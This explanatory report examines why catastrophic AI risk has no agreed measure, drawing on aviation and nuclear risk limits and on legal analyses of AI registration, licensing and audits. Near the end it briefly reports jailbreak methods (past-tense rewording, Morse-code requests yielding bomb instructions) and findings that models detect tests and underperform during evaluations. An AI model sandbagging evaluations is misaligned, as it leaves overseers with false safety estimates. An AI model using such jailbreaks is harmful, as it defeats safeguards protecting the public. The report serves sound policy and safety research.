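# Why catastrophic AI risk has no standard measure, and how law and policy have responded

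## What does it mean to measure a catastrophic risk?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. Researchers and governments worry that these models could contribute to disasters, for instance by helping terrorists acquire a biological weapon, making attacks on critical infrastructure easier, or escaping human control. Many proposals to regulate the models depend on how likely such disasters are and how bad they would be. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have quantified the likelihood and severity of accidents for decades, but nobody has yet produced an agreed measure for AI.

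### Risk, expected harm and catastrophe

In safety engineering, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the wider definition used in business, from ISO 31000, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That includes opportunities as well as losses, so a company can manage its risk well by that definition and still have no estimate of how many outsiders its product might hurt.

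The simplest way to turn likelihood and severity into one number is expected harm. List the possible outcomes, multiply the harm of each (h) by its probability (p), and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Suppose a storm season has a 90% chance of killing nobody, a 9% chance of killing 10 people and a 1% chance of killing 500. The expected harm is 0 + 0.9 + 5, or 5.9 deaths. Most of that total comes from the least likely outcome, whose probability is also the hardest to know. An analyst who put the worst case at 2% rather than 1% would get almost 11 expected deaths.

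For AI, the quantity to measure is often marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. For example, terrorists could already look for weapons instructions before chatbots existed. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its help. To check such a figure, an analyst must estimate the risk both with and without the model, and the difference may be much smaller than the error in either estimate. The risk of a reactor meltdown requires only one estimate, because it is zero without the reactor.

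A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. How large the harm must be is a matter of choice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a low threshold. Its guidance to aircraft makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a separate limit for accidents that kill 100 or more. Each AI law or company policy also sets its own threshold.

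Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk and covers only human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would be catastrophic but nowhere near existential. Existential risk is also harder to measure. Past pandemics, wars and industrial accidents give analysts at least a starting point for estimating how often catastrophes happen, but human extinction has no past cases to count. Its severity is harder to state too, because it depends on whether one counts only the people now alive or also the generations who would never be born.

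### Two hazards with the same expected harm

Imagine two hazards that threaten the same town of 10,000 people. One kills exactly one resident every year. The other has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everybody. The expected harm is the same, one death a year:

steady hazard: 1 × 1 = 1

rare hazard: 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1

Over 50 years, the steady hazard kills 50 people, while the rare one has about a 99.5% chance of killing no one.

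A regulator might still worry more about the rare hazard, because the town can survive losing one resident a year, but the rare event would leave nobody to rebuild. The rare hazard's probability is also harder to check. A few years of death records are enough to confirm the rate of the steady hazard. But if the true annual probability of the rare one were 1 in 1,000, ten times the official figure, the town would still have about a 95% chance of going 50 years without the event, and its records would look the same as if the official figure were correct.

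American reactor regulators considered including this worry in their risk calculations. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths, according to the agency's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. It suggested a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2. If the number of deaths is raised to the power of 1.2, the usual way to apply such a weighting, 10,000 deaths count as about 63,000, and the rare hazard's expected toll rises from 1 to 6.3 equivalent deaths a year. The committee also proposed spending up to $5 million for each equivalent early death averted. That would justify spending up to about $32 million a year to remove the rare hazard, compared with $5 million for the steady one.

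The main objection to giving deaths in rare disasters extra weight is that all deaths should count equally. Money spent at six times the normal rate on rare disasters could have saved more people, on average, from ordinary ones. This disagreement is about values, so calculation cannot settle it. The numerical guidelines that the NRC proposed two years later did not include the weighting.

Arithmetic can distinguish the two hazards, but it takes more than one number. Risk analysts use a graph called an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and, in the usual version, the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people up the side. The steady hazard appears as a single spike at N = 1, with a frequency of one event a year and nothing beyond. The rare hazard is a long flat line at 1 in 10,000 that runs out to 10,000 deaths. On linear axes, the expected harm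 is the area under the curve, which is the same for both hazards even though the shapes are very different. A full measure of a risk is therefore the whole curve of probability against severity, not just the expected harm.

Regulators can then draw a limit on the same graph. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested something close to this in 1967, making the acceptable frequency of an accident depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. In 1981 Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell of the reactor company General Atomics proposed limit lines for deaths and for property damage. Their line for property damage had a slope of −1, so an accident ten times as costly must be ten times as rare. A steeper line would reflect extra aversion to large accidents by requiring the costlier accident to be more than ten times as rare.

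ONR sets its limits in steps rather than along a line. Its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) gives the highest frequency of accidents it regards as tolerable at one facility. That frequency falls tenfold each time the radiation dose to a person off the site rises tenfold, from once a year for the smallest doses to once in 10,000 years for the largest. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the limit for the whole site is once in 100,000 years.

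Only that last limit distinguishes between the town's two hazards. Each resident faces the same 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death from either, so a rule about individual risk treats them alike. A limit of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with 100 or more deaths does not apply to the steady hazard, but the rare hazard exceeds it tenfold.

### Scales and thresholds

Few risk assessments contain a full curve. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of scale. A qualitative scale uses only words, such as "likely" or "severe". A semi-quantitative scale uses ranges, such as a probability of 1–5% or a toll of 10,000–100,000 deaths. A quantitative scale uses numerical values. Ranges can look more exact than they are. Multiplying the two above gives an expected harm anywhere from 100 to 5,000 deaths. Words are even less precise, since two assessors may both write "unlikely" and have very different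 odds in mind.

The FAA ties its words to numbers. Each class of failure has a permitted probability in both forms:

| Severity of the failure | Example of its effect | Permitted likelihood, in words | Permitted average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
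| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, above which a developer must do something more. Debates about AI involve three kinds. A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation used to train a model, a capability threshold limits what the model is able to do, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Training compute is easy to count but is at best an indirect measure of harm. Capabilities are more closely related to harm but take more work to test. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as ideal in theory, but in 2024 they judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable for anyone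 to depend on them. The figures in aviation and nuclear power are risk thresholds, and their history shows how much work it takes to develop a usable one.

### The aviation limit

The regulation on aircraft systems requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance, which does not have the force of law, puts this at one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit applies separately to each failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to crashes as a whole.

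The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. Systems, it reasoned, should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical. So the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

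1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

The first of those inputs was an accident rate, the second a rough estimate, and the third a convenient assumption. The safety record of aircraft in service supports the figure better than this derivation does. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it judges that aircraft safety in service has remained acceptable under the combined system of numbers and design rules.

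No manufacturer could test directly for a probability of one in a billion, since a single airplane would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers calculate the probability instead. They may build a fault tree, which starts from the feared event and works down to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it, or use a failure modes and effects analysis to trace the effects of each part's failure on the whole system. Where a system passes through many states of failure and repair, they may use a Markov model, which assigns a rate to each move from one state to another. The inputs include test data, experience in service and standard probabilities for things like weather and flight conditions. The FAA commissioned the Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study these standard probabilities.

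If a hypothetical plane needs at least one of two pumps, and each fails independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if a fire in one compartment would disable both pumps, and such fires happen once in ten million hours, the true rate is a hundred times the limit. Engineers must therefore look separately for common causes of failure. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also rejects designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. It does not accept a calculation alone as proof, and it considers the probability of mistakes by pilots and mechanics impossible to quantify at present.

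### The nuclear limits

Britain's limits apply to one person's risk of dying in a year. (Koessler and colleagues give them "per plant-year", but ONR's text gives them per person.) For a member of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 and the lower limit is the same. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

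The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace-safety regulator, developed these bands in a document first published in 1988 (HSE, 1988). Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, had recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to ONR, the framework drew on actual industrial data, so operators should compare it with their best estimate of the risk rather than a deliberately pessimistic one. For a complex plant, the estimate comes from probabilistic safety analysis, a model of the whole installation. Analysts estimate how often each fault would start and how often the safety systems would then fail. To estimate the risk that a release of radiation would kill someone off the site, they also account for wind and weather, the size of the dose and the position of a hypothetical person nearby.

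The framework is still changing after almost 40 years. In its July 2026 consultation, ONR (2026) proposed to rename its numerical "targets" as "indicators" and to raise one of the lower levels, the yearly off-site dose below which inspectors seek no further improvement, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. It planned to publish the new principles by the end of 2026 and to revise the risk framework again once a government panel on tolerable risk had reported. Under the draft, the framework has no legal status of its own, and inspectors use it as a guide to where to look.

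The American goals, set out in the NRC policy, compare a reactor's risks with the other risks people face. For an average person living near the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If ordinary accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the goal for reactor accidents would be no more than one in two million. The risks from other causes come from death statistics, but the reactor's risks have to be estimated with a model.

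The NRC published the first method for building such a model in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought pressure for an explicit safety goal, and the advisory committee made a trial proposal in 1980. The NRC then held two public workshops, issued a draft policy in 1982, began a two-year trial in 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986. The committee had warned from the start that independent estimates of the same risk would differ significantly. The 1982 draft therefore described the numbers as an aid to professional judgment and added a guideline closer to what engineers could calculate, a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year of a large-scale core melt.

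Both American measures leave out deliberate attacks. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage, and the NRC kept sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. A terrorist who uses an AI model to make a weapon is also acting deliberately, so neither measure offers a ready-made method for that part of AI risk.

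## What did Guha and colleagues find missing, and why does it matter to regulators?

Aviation and nuclear regulators took decades to settle on numerical measures of risk. Legislators who want to regulate the most dangerous AI models have no such measure, which becomes a problem as soon as they have to define which models the law covers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain why this matters in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a legal analysis of four common proposals for regulating AI in the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing.

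The article has eleven authors. Neel Guha, one of the two lead authors, was studying for a law degree and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford. The other, Christie Lawrence, had earned her law degree there. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Percy Liang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the law professor Daniel Ho, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Guha and colleagues circulated a working paper in 2023. That November, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a short version for policymakers, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. The George Washington Law Review published the final article in December 2024.

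### When a rule misses its aim

The title plays on the "alignment problem" in AI, the worry that a system may not pursue the goals its makers had in mind. In a well-known parable, an executive who wants a more productive office tells a very powerful AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills people for the raw material. Guha and colleagues argue that lawmakers can make the same kind of mistake. They care about some value, write a rule that only roughly stands for it, and then find companies complying in ways that nobody wanted. The article's name for this is regulatory mismatch. In the working paper, Guha and colleagues set out the parallel like this:

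| Problem | Value at stake | Instruction or rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few paperclips | Productivity | Tell an AI system to maximize paperclips | It kills people for raw material |
| Leaks of personal information | Privacy | Require differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to data | Companies choose settings so weak that the data stay exposed |
| Unequal hiring | Fairness | Apply the 80% rule, which flags employers who select one group at less than 80% of the majority's rate | Companies discard the information that best predicts job performance |
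| Release of information on making biological weapons | Safety | Restrict large language models, the systems behind chatbots | People turn to smaller or proprietary models, out of regulators' sight |

In the last row's example, a restriction could also do harm by ending public testing of chatbots. That testing had drawn attention to poor laboratory safety and other weak points in biosecurity, and without it governments might never learn of gaps they could have closed.

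A rule can also achieve its goal but harm something else that lawmakers care about. Guha and colleagues call this value conflict. For example, checking an algorithm for racial bias requires data on race, but privacy law requires agencies to collect as little personal data as they can. When a presidential order required US agencies to assess whether their programs treated groups equally, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered the work.

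Catastrophic risk creates a similar conflict over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Legislators might restrict them to prevent a catastrophe, but outsiders need access to check them for bias. When weighing these aims, legislators can gather evidence on how much bias such access helps to find, but they have no comparable figure for the catastrophes that a restriction would prevent.

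### The missing standard

Registration proposals expose the gap most clearly. A developer would have to give the government information about a model, and most proposals would ban the use of unregistered models. Some would cover AI used in sensitive areas such as law enforcement. Others would cover the most advanced models, whatever their use, but their sponsors disagreed about how to identify those models. Criteria suggested in 2023 and 2024 included dangerous capabilities, being more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4, the amount of computing used in training, and a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

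On page 1512 of the journal, Guha and colleagues explain what goes wrong with a test based on dangerous capabilities. Their argument has five steps:

1. A duty to register binds only some developers, so the law needs a test of who must register.
2. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, the obvious test is whether a model has capabilities that could lead to one.
3. Officials can apply that test only if someone turns it into an objective, measurable standard.
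4. Machine learning research has not produced "agreed-upon standards for how to quantify properties like catastrophic risk".
5. Officials must therefore rely on their own judgment, so they will enforce the duty inconsistently and the law will miss its goal.

The fourth step appeared in the 2023 working paper in almost the same words. It has no footnote of its own, and the article includes no survey of measurement attempts to support it. It is a short remark by people who know the field well, in an article mostly about how government works.

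The fifth step has better evidence, though it comes from restaurants rather than AI. Ho had earlier studied health inspectors who visited the same premises. Even when they observed identical conditions, they disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Those inspectors had a written code to follow, while officials deciding whether a model's abilities "might lead to catastrophe" would have much less guidance.

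The argument is weaker between the third and fourth steps, where it moves from capability to risk. A law could require registration of every model that scored above 70% on a fixed biology exam. Officials could apply that rule quite consistently without knowing how much a score of 70% raises the chance of an attack, but they would have no reason to believe that the exam identifies the dangerous models. Without a risk measure, legislators can still write a clear test, but they cannot tell whether it is a good one. Guha and colleagues make this point separately when they warn that criteria may be so broad that they burden harmless models, or so narrow that they miss dangerous ones.

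A model's abilities also change after its release. Users can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), find better ways to word their requests, or connect it to other software. A regulator might decide in January that a model falls below the limit, then discover in June that a new prompting technique has raised it above the limit, even if the original developer has changed nothing.

Limits on size, measured in training compute or in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), avoid some of this trouble. But better methods let small models do what once took large ones. Regulators would then have to keep lowering the limit and handle a growing number of registrations. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already held more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote. Companies also design products to fit just under a limit. After the United States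 banned exports of its most powerful AI chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell below the threshold.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, can overstate or understate a model's ability. Developers train models on much of the web, so the training data may include the questions and raise the model's score above its real ability. A company that wants to avoid registration could also adjust its model to fail the test while keeping the ability. For catastrophic risk, understating ability is the worse error because it leaves a dangerous model unregistered.

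### Licenses, disclosures and audits

Registration needs only a standard for which models are covered, while licensing also needs one for what a model must achieve to get a license. Most licensing proposals would cover fewer models than registration and burden them more heavily, so a mistake about coverage would have larger consequences. Guha and colleagues compare the second standard with car safety standards. Crash tests work because they imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use to imitate, and its developer may not know what customers will do with it. Developers also update models often, so regulators would have to decide how large a change requires a new application.

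The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses some AI. It approved its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. It has also begun to let manufacturers agree in advance on certain updates. A program that looks for tumors in scans does one task, and the FDA can compare its answers with later diagnoses. But regulators have no similar way to check whether a chatbot has made a terrorist attack more likely.

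Disclosure leaves the work to the developer, who then publishes the result, but it is still difficult because some disclosures require forecasts. A federal guide to assessing algorithms, for instance, calls for developers to outline a project's potential impacts or risks. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can say beforehand which impacts are more likely and how serious they would be, the two components of risk. Because forecasting is difficult, American securities law protects companies from liability for some forecasts that turn out wrong. Without a shared method, readers also could not compare one developer's forecast with another's.

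Finally, auditors need a standard to audit against. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools, then twice delayed enforcing it, partly because so many people asked what the audits had to contain. The final rule told auditors to compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. Those auditors can count hiring decisions, but an auditor of catastrophic risk would usually have no catastrophes to count and would instead have to judge the quality of someone's tests and reasoning.

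Legislators also cannot expect to get a standard quickly once they ask for one. The FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967. A standard for describing fingerprint ridges followed in 1986, but American airports and visa offices did not all begin taking ten fingerprints until 2008. AI models, unlike fingerprints, will change while a standard is being developed.

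### Chatbots, Wikipedia and biological weapons

The article's main example is biological weapons. In 2023 *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?*, by Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a class exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour about how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, outlined how to produce them, and gave advice on suppliers, laboratory protocols and outside help. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make viruses capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified them. Newspapers and magazines covered the result, and Guha and colleagues count reports like these among the reasons for proposals to halt, restrict, register or license language models.

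Guha and colleagues object that the exercise left out marginal risk, the risk chatbots add beyond existing sources. If a library or search engine gives the same help, restricting chatbots will prevent few attacks. In an appendix, they compare the chatbots' answers with passages from Wikipedia. The passages name the same four viruses, discuss the worry that someone could make a virus from synthetic DNA, and mention that countries control dangerous biological agents unevenly. They judge Wikipedia's pointers "substantially similar" to those in the MIT paper and add that chatbots often state falsehoods convincingly.

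The comparison covers only the choice of virus, the general method and the supply of materials, which is less than that verdict suggests. Soice and colleagues also reported detailed protocols, help with troubleshooting and advice to hire a laboratory, but the appendix has no matching Wikipedia passages for these. The quotations come from five Wikipedia articles and were chosen by people who already knew what they were looking for. A beginner would have had to find the passages and work out how they fitted together, and a chatbot may help most with that.

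But the MIT exercise could not establish marginal risk either. The paper's abstract mentions no second group of students working with a search engine alone, and none of the students tried to make anything. Together, the two papers support no stronger conclusion than Guha and colleagues' judgment that the precise marginal risk was "still unclear".

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, still lists as an open question, as of mid-2025, whether AI models could significantly increase the risk of chemical or biological attacks. Hadfield also notes that leading scientists disagree sharply about the dangers of AI in general. The Wikipedia comparison is now little help in answering the question because it used answers from 2023 chatbots. Marginal risk has to be estimated again for each generation of models, and the baseline also changes as search engines and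 laboratory services improve.

Guha and colleagues also draw on an earlier scare, which began in 2010 when a company announced that it had made a life form with a computer-designed genome. Congress held a hearing, and commentators warned that amateurs would soon build viruses at home. Three years later, a study for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The comparison is a fair warning against panic, but a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one.

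Their practical suggestion does not depend on who is right about chatbots. They ask whether open models, laboratories able to make pathogens, or suppliers of the raw materials will multiply fastest. If open models will, governments may do better to control the laboratories and suppliers, for example by investigating DNA manufacturers outside the industry group whose members screen orders. Such checks would make a biological attack harder whether the attacker had learned from a chatbot or a textbook. They would not help against a cyberattack or an AI system that escaped human control, since neither needs a laboratory.

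### Reporting, audits and no new agency

Guha and colleagues think the government first needs information. Companies may learn of new dangers in their own models, but officials have few ways to discover those dangers or check what companies tell them. Their first recommendation is therefore adverse event reporting, in which developers and users tell a regulator when something goes wrong. The FDA already requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, and uses the reports to look for patterns. Stanford HAI presented adverse event reporting to policymakers as a way to learn about risks without drastically expanding the government's capacity.

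Reporting works best for harms that happen often. A regulator might receive no reports of a catastrophe even when the risk is serious, just as the town in the previous section might go 50 years without its rare disaster. The regulator would learn more from reports of near misses, such as a case where a model gave dangerous help and someone intervened in time. Aviation and workplace-safety agencies already collect reports of hazards as well as accidents, and Guha and colleagues cite their systems as examples to follow.

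Guha and colleagues also recommend audits by outsiders, with public oversight of the auditors, because companies have controlled audits in the past. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have narrowed the audit's scope, and it made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the audit. In randomized trials of environmental audits, auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds rather than by the companies they inspected.

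The article's model for an overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work. Researchers have found that its inspections improve audits. Still, the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed in 2022, although financial auditors have had well over a century of practice. Because AI lacks such standards, an AI audit could more realistically establish whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run and followed its own safety procedures, which would be useful to know but would not measure the remaining risk.

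Guha and colleagues advise against a new agency for all AI. At least eight federal agencies already regulate some use of it, from medical devices to self-driving cars, and a new one would have to coordinate with them or take over their powers. It would also struggle to hire, since fewer than 1% of 2022's AI PhD graduates went into public service. The argument is strong for recruitment software and medical scanners but weaker for catastrophic risk, because the eight agencies deal mainly with matters such as consumer protection, housing and finance, and none focuses mainly on catastrophes from general-purpose models.

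Finally, Guha and colleagues advise Congress not to assume that someone else can easily turn phrases like "dangerous capabilities" into neutral technical rules. If Congress enacts only the phrase, companies and officials will decide how much danger is acceptable, which is a political choice.

### The case for registering first

Cuéllar had already backed a different proposal in July 2023, when he, Gillian Hadfield and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. As Hadfield describes it, developers would have to tell the government how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, what tests they ran, and what they know about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep the information confidential. Developers would not have to pass any test, but they could face penalties for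 false or incomplete answers.

The registry would at first cover models just beyond GPT-4, the largest available at the time. Hadfield explains that this threshold marked the point beyond which the state could no longer see what companies were building, and was not an estimate of where danger begins. Governments register land, companies and cars for similar reasons, and a car gets its identification number before anyone knows whether it will crash. On this view, the five-step argument fails at its second step, because a register meant to collect information does not need a test of catastrophic capability, and nobody will be able to design a good test without that information.

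That resolves the objection that officials could not say who must register, but the practical objections remain. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials, whose sponsors must by law report results to a federal database. Almost 55% of the trials in the sample had broken the rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. Guha and colleagues also fear that paperwork would discourage academic and open-source researchers, who have supplied much of what the public knows about large models. Hadfield accepts that the burden has to be weighed against the benefit and wants to keep the required disclosures to a minimum. To enforce registration, Hadfield would make business customers check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. This would give developers a commercial reason to register.

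The two sides are closer than their recommendations suggest. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that registration would give each model an official identity, so regulators could tell which system an incident report concerns and whom to contact. Their first recommendation would work better with a register. They also suggest that developers could register their tests before deployment, including the data and metrics they plan to use, as sponsors of clinical trials do. That would make it harder for a company to publish only its flattering results.

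President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a set size and to share the results of certain safety tests. According to Hadfield, it did not specify which tests to run. Officials under such an order can collect a great deal of information and still be unable to compare models. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.

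A government with a registry would still need to measure risk to act on what it learned. Hadfield wants the government to be able to suspend a model's registration, and so halt its use, if "significant enough risks" come to light, which means someone must decide how much risk is significant enough. Hadfield also proposes that governments license private firms to devise and run safety tests. One target these firms might enforce is that a model must not make it more likely than existing tools already do that a terrorist group could develop a biological weapon. This would limit marginal risk, but Hadfield concedes that the science for making robust evaluations does not yet exist.

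## Why has no agreed measure emerged?

People who try to measure the catastrophic risk of a frontier AI model have no record of past catastrophes to start from, whereas aviation regulators had a record of crashes. They also cannot model a fixed machine with one purpose, as reactor analysts could. Some obstacles are gaps in data that companies or governments could fill, but others would remain however much data they collected.

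### Too few disasters to count

The most direct way to estimate a probability is to count how often something has happened. But no AI model has yet caused mass deaths, and general-purpose chatbots came into wide use only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

A record without disasters still contains some information. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and n independent trials pass without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as their upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

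(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 parachutes all open in a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 (the 95% upper bound). To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one trial fails.

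AI's short history provides little reassurance by this standard. If each of the four years since ChatGPT's release counts as one trial, the exact equation, which is needed because the approximation is poor for so few trials, gives an upper bound of 53% a year. The clean record alone cannot rule out a risk that high, though the true risk may be far lower. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed constant while the models became far more capable.

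Tests of a model provide many more trials, though still too few. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a billion queries a day, that would mean three million harmful answers daily, and even a rate of one in a million would mean 1,000. Most harmful answers have no consequences, so estimating the risk of catastrophe from their rate also requires a risk model, an explicit account of the steps from a model's answer to a disaster.

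Testers can find more failures by concentrating on inputs likely to cause them. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.

### Do incident reports give a base rate?

Smaller AI incidents are more common than disasters, and those disclosed in 2026 give analysts more cases to study, but not yet a usable base rate (a general frequency from which to start an estimate). Ziosi and colleagues describe weaknesses in the main incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Many depend on voluntary reports, so they may capture the events that attract the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

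An incident rate also needs a denominator, such as the amount of AI use. If reported incidents doubled in a year when use quadrupled, the rate per use would have halved. If companies had also become twice as likely to report an incident, the true rate would have fallen by three-quarters. Analysts know little about how much AI is used or how likely companies are to report incidents. Developers publish few usage figures, and researchers often have to rely on surveys and voluntary reports to reconstruct how people use models.

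Even with a complete count of small incidents, estimating how often large ones will happen would require a long extrapolation. If AI incidents costing at least $1 million happened 100 times a year, and the frequency fell tenfold each time the cost rose tenfold, incidents costing at least $1 billion would happen once every ten years. If the frequency fell a hundredfold instead, they would happen once every 10,000 years. A few years of data on small incidents may fit both curves about equally well. The extrapolation also assumes that large disasters are bigger versions of small ones, but a pandemic that someone started with a model's help would have little in common with a chatbot's bad medical advice.

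Incidents are better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how often it will happen. An analyst who assumed that a safeguard never fails should drop that assumption after one disclosed failure.

### Why tests differ from real use

The 3/n formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use, which is more realistic for parachutes than for AI models. Suppose a tester writes three million prompts by rewording 1,000 basic requests, and the model treats all versions of a request alike. The tester has only 1,000 independent trials, so the upper bound is 0.3% rather than one in a million.

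It is harder to make tests resemble real use, because developers release general-purpose models without knowing what people will do with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the resulting "evaluation gap" between tests and real use. In one medical study it cites, models with strong benchmark scores produced unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, training models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but hardly changed their benchmark scores.

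Attackers make the problem worse because they do not choose inputs at random. Suppose only one request in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users would rarely come across it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time and share it. Researchers have bypassed safeguards by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from leading companies.

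Developers can block each attack method once they know about it, and attackers then look for another. A test can therefore measure how well a model resists known attacks, but the success rate of future attacks depends on what people invent next. Mechanical parts do not adapt in this way. The American aviation and nuclear limits do not cover sabotage, whereas misuse is a large part of what people fear from AI.

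Unlike a parachute, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability during evaluations. A test that finds no danger may therefore show only that the model recognized it was being tested, and more trials of the same kind would not correct the error.

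Finally, the model that people use may differ from the one that developers tested. Guha and colleagues warned that users can retrain models and connect them to new tools. Ziosi and colleagues add that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker software tools than later users will. Even three million trials without a failure in one setup therefore do not establish the failure rate in another.

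### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to compensate for the shortage of trials. Each answer is either harmful or not, but a model may give a harmful answer to the same question once in a thousand attempts. They call this frequency the question's elicitation probability. Testers can use it to rank questions by danger even when no harmful answer has appeared.

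The method estimates how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of questions grows. The top 1% of questions indicates what to expect from the worst question in 100, and the top 0.1% from the worst in 1,000. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

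They tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time.

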